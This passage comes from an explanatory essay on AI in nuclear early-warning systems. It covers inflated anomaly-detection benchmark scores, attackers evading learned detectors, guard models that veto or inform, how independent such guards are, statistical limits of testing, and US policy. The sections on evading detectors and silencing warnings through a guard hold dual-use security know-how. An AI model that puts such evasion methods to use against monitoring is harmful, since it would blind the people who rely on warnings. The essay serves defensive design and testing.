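
$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

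From 2018 onwards, many researchers calculated it after a step called point adjustment, which counts every point in a continuous anomaly as found if the detector flags any one of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the rationale that an operator who gets one correct flag can look at the surrounding data and find the rest.

But random flags will usually hit a long anomaly at least once. Suppose a recording has 10,000 points, including ten anomalies of 100 points each, and a program flags 3% of all points at random. It flags about 30 anomalous points and 270 normal ones, for an $F_1$ of 0.05. Its chance of hitting a given anomaly at least once, however, is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or 95%. Point adjustment counts every point in a hit anomaly as detected, about 950 points on average, which raises the $F_1$ to 0.86.

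According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues reported in 2022 that random scores beat leading detectors on most real benchmark datasets with point adjustment and did worst without it. Point adjustment can also greatly raise a real detector's score. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the score for the same set of flags from 0.32 to 0.85.

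Researchers have since designed stricter scores. Some require a detector to find a minimum share of each anomaly, and *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes others that require consistency over time. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacements on the output of programs with no skill at detecting anomalies. With each replacement, a single random attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the 250 recordings.

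The results changed when Lyu kept only the best of several random attempts, much as a researcher might try many random starting points and report only the best run. On a score called affiliation $F_1$, the best of three attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. With scores based on the area under a precision-recall curve, that share was still only about 8% with 41 attempts. Readers therefore need to know which score a paper used and how many runs the reported result was chosen from.

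Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued in 2021 that popular benchmarks contained wrong labels and anomalies so obvious that a single line of code could find them. Anomalies are also far too common in many of these benchmarks. In the five other collections that Lyu used, the typical share of anomalous points ranged from 2% to 10%.

Point adjustment is also poorly suited to warning systems because it gives a flag at the end of an anomaly as much credit as one at the start. *Navigating the Metric Maze* describes variants that count only flags within the first few time steps of an anomaly. Tests of an anomaly detector for missile warning would need such a rule, because a correct flag 20 minutes after a false alert could come too late to matter.

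### When the attacker plans for the guard

Even a fair benchmark usually contains no attacks designed to evade the detector. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) note in related work on the Purdue reactor that false data have bypassed conventional estimators and failure detectors. Learned detectors can also be bypassed. In 2020 Alessandro Erba and colleagues showed, with data from water systems, that an attacker could evade reconstruction-based detectors while altering only a minority of the sensors.

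A secret second detector makes evasion harder. In experiments by Anand and colleagues, attacks designed to evade the conventional detector set off a TimesFM detector that the attacker didn't know about. They also simulated an attacker who could query the TimesFM detector and tried to evade both. This attacker caused an error 91 times smaller than when evading the conventional detector alone. The result is encouraging, but the test had ten trials, a single sensor and a brief search, and they call it preliminary.

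UNIDIR warns that a defence tuned to one kind of attack may work less well against others. Hruby and Miller add that any AI used for defence gives attackers a new target, either the algorithm or the data it uses.

### What a guard costs and what it adds

A guard runs all the time, so a small error rate produces many false flags. With one test a minute and a false-positive rate of 0.1%,

$$60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 0.001 \approx 526$$

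false flags a year, or about ten a week. The 0.5% that the TimesFM detector achieved in simulation would give about 2,600. If a real fault occurred once a year and the guard always caught it, only one flag in 527 would be genuine.

At this pace, limiting false flags to one a year would require a false-positive rate of about one in 526,000. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about three years of healthy operation without a false flag, and any change to the sensors or software could mean starting the three years again.

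The benefit appears when the system issues an alert. Suppose the guard blocks 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones. Of the alerts that remain, 10% of the original false ones have survived and 95% of the real ones, so surviving multiplies the odds that an alert is real by

$$\frac{0.95}{0.10} = 9.5.$$

This is useful evidence, though much weaker than the factor of 99 from the independent confirming sensor in the earlier illustration. The combination also misses more real attacks than the warning system alone. If the warning system misses 1% of them, the combination misses $1 - 0.99 \times 0.95$, or about 6%.

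The factor of 9.5 assumes that the guard is equally likely to block every false alarm. If a tenth of them have a cause that also makes the guard fail, and the guard blocks 90% of the rest, 19% of false alarms get through and the factor falls to 5. Developers who tested the guard only on ordinary faults would not discover this weakness.

The 5% is even more doubtful, because nobody has a set of real nuclear attacks on which to measure it.

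### A real attack is also an anomaly

A guard trained on quiet years would find a real attack extremely abnormal. That is a problem of principle, and better training on quiet data won't remove it. When unusual data $x$ arrive, an officer wants to know whether they come from a fault or an attack:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid x)}{P(\text{attack} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{attack})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{fault})}{P(x \mid \text{attack})}.$$

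An anomaly detector estimates how likely $x$ is when nothing is happening, and that quantity doesn't appear in the formula. A very high anomaly score makes it implausible that nothing is happening, but it doesn't distinguish a fault from an attack.

The reactor study had a mild form of this difficulty. After training on 47 recordings of full operating cycles, the autoencoder still couldn't reproduce an emergency shutdown well enough, so Vasili and colleagues trained it further on 20 recorded shutdowns. They could also specify in the program how each signal should behave during a shutdown. Missile-warning developers have no recordings of a nuclear attack to train on. They could use simulated attacks instead, but the guard would then accept data that resembled the simulations, and the false data in November 1979 came from a simulated attack.

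The anomaly detector could also miss a real attack. If replayed recordings of a quiet sky hid the attack from every sensor it monitors, with no detectable break between the live and recorded data, the detector would have little to flag, because a quiet sky is what the sensors normally show.

Anomaly detection works better when it looks for signs of malfunction that an incoming missile wouldn't cause, such as a change in the temperature of a satellite's detector, a shift in the stars in its field of view or a radar clock that has been set back. Even these signs are ambiguous in a crisis, because an enemy might jam or damage sensors just before attacking, and a failing sensor could then be part of the evidence for an attack.

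Past false alarms suggest that an anomaly detector's usefulness depends heavily on which data it compares. In June 1980, an ordinary program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its main computer's results would have caught the error without any machine learning. In November 1979, a detector that examined only the display would have flagged the false attack as abnormal, but it would have flagged a real attack too. It would have needed the direct satellite feeds to find a contradiction. In 1983, a check on the health of Oko's sensor might have found nothing wrong, because the sensor was detecting real sunlight.

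### Veto, lower confidence or inform

Designers also have to decide what happens to a flagged alert. The table continues the example of a guard that flags 90% of false alarms and 5% of real alerts, so a flag divides the odds that an alert is real by 18.

| Chance that the alert is real | Before the guard's result | If the guard passes it | If the guard flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1% | 9% | 0.06% |
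| Severe crisis | 50% | 90% | 5% |

A guard with a veto would suppress flagged alerts. This would spare the crew most false alarms in the quiet period, but in the crisis it would hide alerts that have a one in 20 chance of being real. The crew could not catch the guard's mistakes because they would never see the alerts. Anyone who could make the guard raise flags could also silence the warning system without tampering with the warning model.

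The same objection applies to a repair that Anand and colleagues tried. When their detector flagged a reading, they replaced it with the forecast. This reduced the error in their simulation of a spring, whose motion is regular. In missile warning, a forecast based on readings from before a launch would show no launch, so the repair could erase the first evidence of one.

A guard can instead lower the alert's confidence score. If the score was 94% and a flag divides the odds by 18, the screen would show about 47%. This keeps the alert in view, but the officer can't tell whether 47% means an ambiguous object recorded by healthy sensors or a clear missile track from a sensor that may be broken, and the two need different checks. An officer who separately learns of the sensor problem might also discount the alert again. The calculation also needs an error rate for real attacks, which would be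 a guess for the reasons above.

A guard that only informs displays its finding beside the alert and its score without changing either. The finding might be "radar clock 0.4 seconds slow since 03:50", which the crew can check. Some learned methods can produce findings like this. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) recovers explicit equations that link a plant's sensor readings to its controllers' commands, so an alarm can show which rule the data broke. In tests on data from a water-treatment testbed, this improved both detection and explanation. But *SRLR* looks for tampered controllers and assumes that the sensor readings are trustworthy, so a missile-warning guard would need a different kind of rule.

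Using the anomaly detector only to inform the crew has a weakness too, because it depends on how they respond. People who receive ten false flags a week may stop reading them. A crew might also come to treat every flag as proof of a fault, which would in practice give the detector a veto.

Human checkers already have comparable powers. Hruby and Miller write that NORAD's analysts cut the notification short if they judge a threat erroneous. In Russia, an automatic warning goes to the leadership while the duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking the warning. A person makes the judgement in both countries, but the American arrangement is closer to a veto and the Russian one is closer to informing.

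For an alert that could lead to retaliation, informing is the best of the three designs. A veto makes more sense for automatic actions, such as the fully automated workflows that the Defense Innovation Unit wants. A flag could stop the automatic step while the alert still went to the crew. A false flag would then cause some delay but wouldn't hide an attack.

The guard should also report on sensors that detect nothing. If it finds that a radar's data may be stale, the crew should stop treating the radar's lack of detections as evidence against an infrared alert. A guard that runs only after an alert can't warn the crew beforehand that an empty screen is unreliable.

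### What makes a guard independent

A second model adds little protection if it fails whenever the first one does. Its independence depends mostly on where it gets its data. In the reactor study, the attacker could alter signals inside the control network but not at the lowest layer, closest to the physical process. A detector with its own feed from that layer could have found the replay directly by comparing that feed with the signals in the control network. The autoencoder received the falsified stream, so it had to infer the replay from contradictions in that data.

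For missile warning, the guard should therefore take sensor data as early in the chain as possible, by a separate route, and also receive measurements that the warning model doesn't use, such as detector temperatures and clock signals. A guard that works only from the warning model's internal features can't recover anything the model has already discarded or distorted.

An anomaly detector trained on the same recordings as the warning model may learn to treat an undetected fault in them as normal. One that retrains itself on recent data can gradually come to accept a drifting sensor's readings. Training the detector on separate recordings and then freezing it reduces these risks, but a frozen detector will raise more false flags as equipment ages and seasons change, until engineers approve an update.

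The anomaly detector also needs its own software, hardware and maintenance staff, because otherwise one defective update could disable both it and the fusion model. The two can't be completely separated if they use the same satellite, since a fault in the satellite's sensor affects every copy of its data. Protecting against such a fault requires a second sensor, however the models are arranged.

Using different network designs provides less independence than any of these, because when an autoencoder and a classifier receive the same perfect forgery, nothing in their input shows that it is false.

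## How can such a system be tested before anyone relies on it?

Somebody has to show that the whole warning system works before it can influence a nuclear decision, whether it depends on separate sensors, a guard or a trained crew. The obvious test, running the system on harmless events and counting the false alarms, would take a very long time because false alarms that could start a war have to be extremely rare.

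### The rule of three

If a system raises a false alarm on each event with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent events without a false alarm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 events without a false alarm. At 100 suspicious events a year, collecting that many would take 300 years. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 events.

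A tester could reach 30,000 much sooner by counting every fire and explosion that the satellites detect, which would take six years at 5,000 a year. But most of those events look nothing like an attack, so a clean record on them is weak evidence that the system will handle the difficult ones. The events also have to be independent, and 100 detections of one forest fire are closer to one trial than to 100. The same limit applies to misses. A tester would need to see the system detect about 300 launches in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them.

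Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that reliability by running a single copy would take more than 300,000 years. In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that, without strong other evidence, software that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

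### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce a million events in a few days, including mass attacks that nobody has ever recorded. The trouble is that the result applies to the simulator's events. Let $u$ be the share of real events that are unlike anything in the simulator. The real false-alarm rate is then

$$p = (1-u)\,p_{\text{simulated}} + u\,p_{\text{other}}.$$

A million simulated events without an error put $p_{\text{simulated}}$ below three in a million. But if one real event in 1,000 is of a kind not simulated, and the model gets a tenth of those wrong, the real error rate is about one in 10,000, more than 30 times the simulated bound. If nothing is known about how the model handles unfamiliar events, the tester has to show that $u$, the share of real events that are unfamiliar, is below one in 10,000. By the rule of three, that still takes 30,000 real events.

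To simulate an attack, the simulator's designers also have to assume which missiles an enemy would use, where it would launch them from, what decoys and jamming it would use, and how the sensors would perform in those conditions. The designers can check the sensor physics against measurements, but they can't check their assumptions about the enemy's plan that way.

Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out, because one realistic simulated event that the model gets wrong is enough to show a weakness. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires test plans to cover simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". It also requires testers to hold an independent dataset that the developers never see and that has no example in common with the training data. However, that dataset may be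 synthetic, and two datasets with no example in common can still come from the same simulator and share its mistakes, so a tester who relies on synthetic data needs a separately built simulator to get independent evidence.

### A test programme

Since counting errors can't establish a very low error rate, testers have to look for failures deliberately. The programme below starts with cheap tests on recorded data and ends with live operation. Before they begin, testers should write down which results would stop deployment, because failures are easy to explain away once a project has taken several years and a lot of money.

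| Step | Test | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt one channel at a time | One faulty sensor produces an alert that should require two, or hides a launch that healthy sensors clearly recorded |
| 2 | Corrupt several channels through a shared cause | One cause produces apparent confirmation by both infrared and radar |
| 3 | Feed reconstructed past incidents into an isolated copy of the system | A known false alarm appears as a credible attack, with nothing on screen to contradict it |
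| 4 | Feed in contradictory and stale data | The system accepts data past their age limit, or reports high confidence without showing the conflict |
| 5 | Compare confidence with accuracy in steps 1 to 4 | Scores stay high while errors increase |
| 6 | Run the model beside the existing system, without authority | The model misses a launch that the existing system detected, or reports an attack for reasons that engineers can't find and remove |
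| 7 | Test crews and the model together | Crews judge alerts less well with the model than without it |
| 8 | Repeat the tests after every update | The new version fails a critical case that the old one passed |

Tests for single faults can follow the MuViS-C benchmark's grid of faults, channels and severities. Brandt and colleagues call a model robust if a change to its input doesn't move its output beyond a given tolerance, so someone has to set that tolerance. For a warning system, it should cover consequences, such as whether an alert appears, as well as the average error.

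There are too many possible combinations of correlated faults to test them all. A system with 20 channels, each subject to ten faults at 20 severities, would need 4,000 single-fault tests but 7.6 million tests of two channels at once. Testers can reduce the number by starting with what the channels share. They might set back the common clock, delay the common relay or install a defective version of the common software, then follow the effects through every channel.

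There are too few reconstructed incidents to provide much statistical evidence, but failing even one would be strong evidence against the system. The tests could include the exercise data of November 1979, the corrupted missile counts of June 1980, the sunlit clouds of 1983 and the two Japanese earthquakes that software treated as one in 2018. The original sensor recordings are mostly secret or may no longer exist, so testers would have to rebuild them in part. They should also vary the details and keep the variants from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to recognise famous cases. The 1980 fault arose in a step after the analysis, so the isolated copy has to include the message processors and displays.

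To test how the system handles stale and contradictory data, a tester could pair today's infrared recording with yesterday's radar recording, or remove a radar track when the radar should be able to detect the object. The tester could also remove the track while the object is still below the radar's horizon, when the lack of radar data should not change the system's assessment.

Testers can check whether reported confidence is accurate more easily for sensor faults than for real attacks, because they can inject as many faults as they like. Suppose they collect 100 alerts that the system issued with 90% confidence while a sensor was faulty. If that confidence is accurate, about ten of the alerts should be false, and 20 or more would be false in only about one in 500 such tests. Testers should repeat this check for each type of fault, using a realistic mix of launches and harmless events.

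In the sixth step, often called shadow running, the model receives live data but the crew doesn't see its output. This is the first test with the real mix of events, and it includes real launches for which the correct answer is known. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses has a category for domestic and cooperative launches that warning sensors will probably detect and that could become reportable events. Still, a year with 100 suspicious events and no false alarm shows only that the false-alarm rate for such events is below about 3%. If engineers change the model to fix an error, the count has to restart.

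Shadow running can't show how the model changes the crew's behaviour. To test that, crews need to work on an isolated simulator under the real time limit, with some of the model's verdicts wrong. Experiments elsewhere found that people often accept a machine's errors, so testing the model alone could miss the most important failure, which is a crew accepting a wrong verdict. The test should compare how the same crews perform with the model and with their existing tools.

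Updates cause the most difficult problem. If developers retrain a model every month and 100 suspicious events occur in a year, each version meets about eight of them. Even if a version raises no false alarms on those eight, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 31%. Nearly all the evidence for a new version must therefore come from repeating the earlier steps. The Pentagon's manual requires test plans to state when and how often models are retrained and what retesting follows. It also calls for testers to support a return to earlier versions if problems appear. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the Defense Innovation Unit's preference for automated retraining in operational use, unless each new version is tested before it goes live.

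### What a formal guarantee covers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no finite test can do. Brandt and colleagues describe certified robustness methods as guaranteeing stable predictions "within a specified perturbation set". For a model $f$ and an input $x$, the guarantee is

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ in a set } D.$$

The set $D$ might contain every disturbance that changes each reading by at most $\epsilon$. If the model's score is a weighted sum of readings with weights $w_i$, and its verdict depends on whether the score $a$ is above or below zero, such a disturbance can move the score by at most $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. The verdict is therefore safe whenever

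$$|a| > \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A program can calculate the lowest and highest values that each layer of a neural network could produce, then use these bounds to calculate those of the next layer. The bounds are often loose, so a failure to certify an input doesn't prove that a harmful disturbance exists.

The simple classifier used earlier to compare confidence methods adds an infrared and a radar reading. If both are −1, the probability of a missile is 12%. The guarantee holds as long as each reading changes by less than one standard deviation, because the sum then stays below zero. A radar bias of three standard deviations raises the probability to 73%, and the proof, though correct, doesn't cover a change that large.

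Making $D$ larger doesn't always help. If a guarantee covered every possible radar reading, the radar could never change the verdict and would be useless. A small set doesn't cover a replay either, because a replay substitutes a whole recording that may be far from the true readings. The guarantee also shows only that the verdict is stable, which doesn't make it correct. If the model mistakes a fire for a missile, a certificate shows only that it would make the same mistake with slightly different readings.

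A rule outside the network can give a stronger guarantee for one important case. If the system can display "confirmed" only when separate infrared and radar chains have each reported a detection, then no radar reading, however extreme, can produce a confirmation without an infrared detection. This follows directly from the rule, but it assumes that the chains are separate and that the component applying the rule works.

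### What the official rules require

The manual took effect in December 2024. It requires testers to use independent data that includes erroneous inputs, and to evaluate how well users can interpret a system and recognise unexpected behaviour. It sets no maximum error rate and lets each programme choose its performance measures. It excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it would not cover a language model if a contractor used one to read the intelligence reports in the Defense Innovation Unit's proposed system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports the earlier tests done during development.

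These documents may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directed the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI and revise their policies to match. It gave them 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, to be published only "where appropriate". It also ordered that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, be updated within 90 days.

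According to LawAI, a legal research group, Congress also required a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would go further by writing test criteria into law and creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That repository could supply test cases for the third step of the programme. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that has to do the testing.

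The draft is not yet law. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in early December.

Published rules for missile warning are strictly worded but give no error rate to test against. Falcone (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, quotes a Pentagon handbook that describes attack warning as "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring". The 2011 instruction is more useful because it defines the errors, at least for the theater network. A "false report" is a released report of a missile event that didn't occur or didn't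 meet the release criteria, and a "mission failure" is a real event that an operator didn't release. If a system fault causes false reports, operators must, if necessary, stop transmitting until the fault is fixed. But the military blacked out the ten measures it uses to judge the network's performance. Without a tolerated error rate, outsiders can't calculate how many events a replacement would need to handle without error.

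### Who decides, and who can check

The best-known rules on AI and nuclear weapons concern the final decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to check compliance.

A month later, Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 became law. As quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the section's heading as "Sense of Congress", a form that normally states a view without creating an enforceable duty. The section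 also protects the validation of communications from command authorities, which are the orders sent to forces, not the incoming sensor data. Encode, the advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning.

The Senate committee's draft would turn part of this policy into a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the draft doesn't ban AI from nuclear targeting. It wouldn't keep AI out of early warning either.

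An earlier rule came closer to covering early warning. A framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. Informing a president plausibly includes warning of an attack. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The 2026 memorandum's public text has no clause on nuclear weapons, though it ordered a classified annex.

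A president who sees only "missile, 94%" and then orders a launch has made a human decision, and would comply with both the 2024 statement and the proposed ban. Neither requires that anyone be able to check whether the 94% came from a faulty sensor. Requiring that a human be able to verify the evidence would demand more, because officers would need independent evidence and the skill and time to read it.

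Existing texts contain parts of such a rule. The Senate draft would require autonomous systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill text published by Senator Chris Coons (U.S. Senate, 2026) would preserve operators' ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. These provisions mainly concern whether a weapon is behaving as intended. They would help a warning crew notice a malfunctioning model, but not forged data fed to a model that is working normally.

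Testers can check a rule about who decides by reading the procedures and tracing who has authority to act. To check a rule about verifying alerts, they need to run an experiment. They could give crews a mix of true and false alerts, with only the evidence and time they would have in service, and count how often the crews tell the two apart when the model's verdict is wrong.
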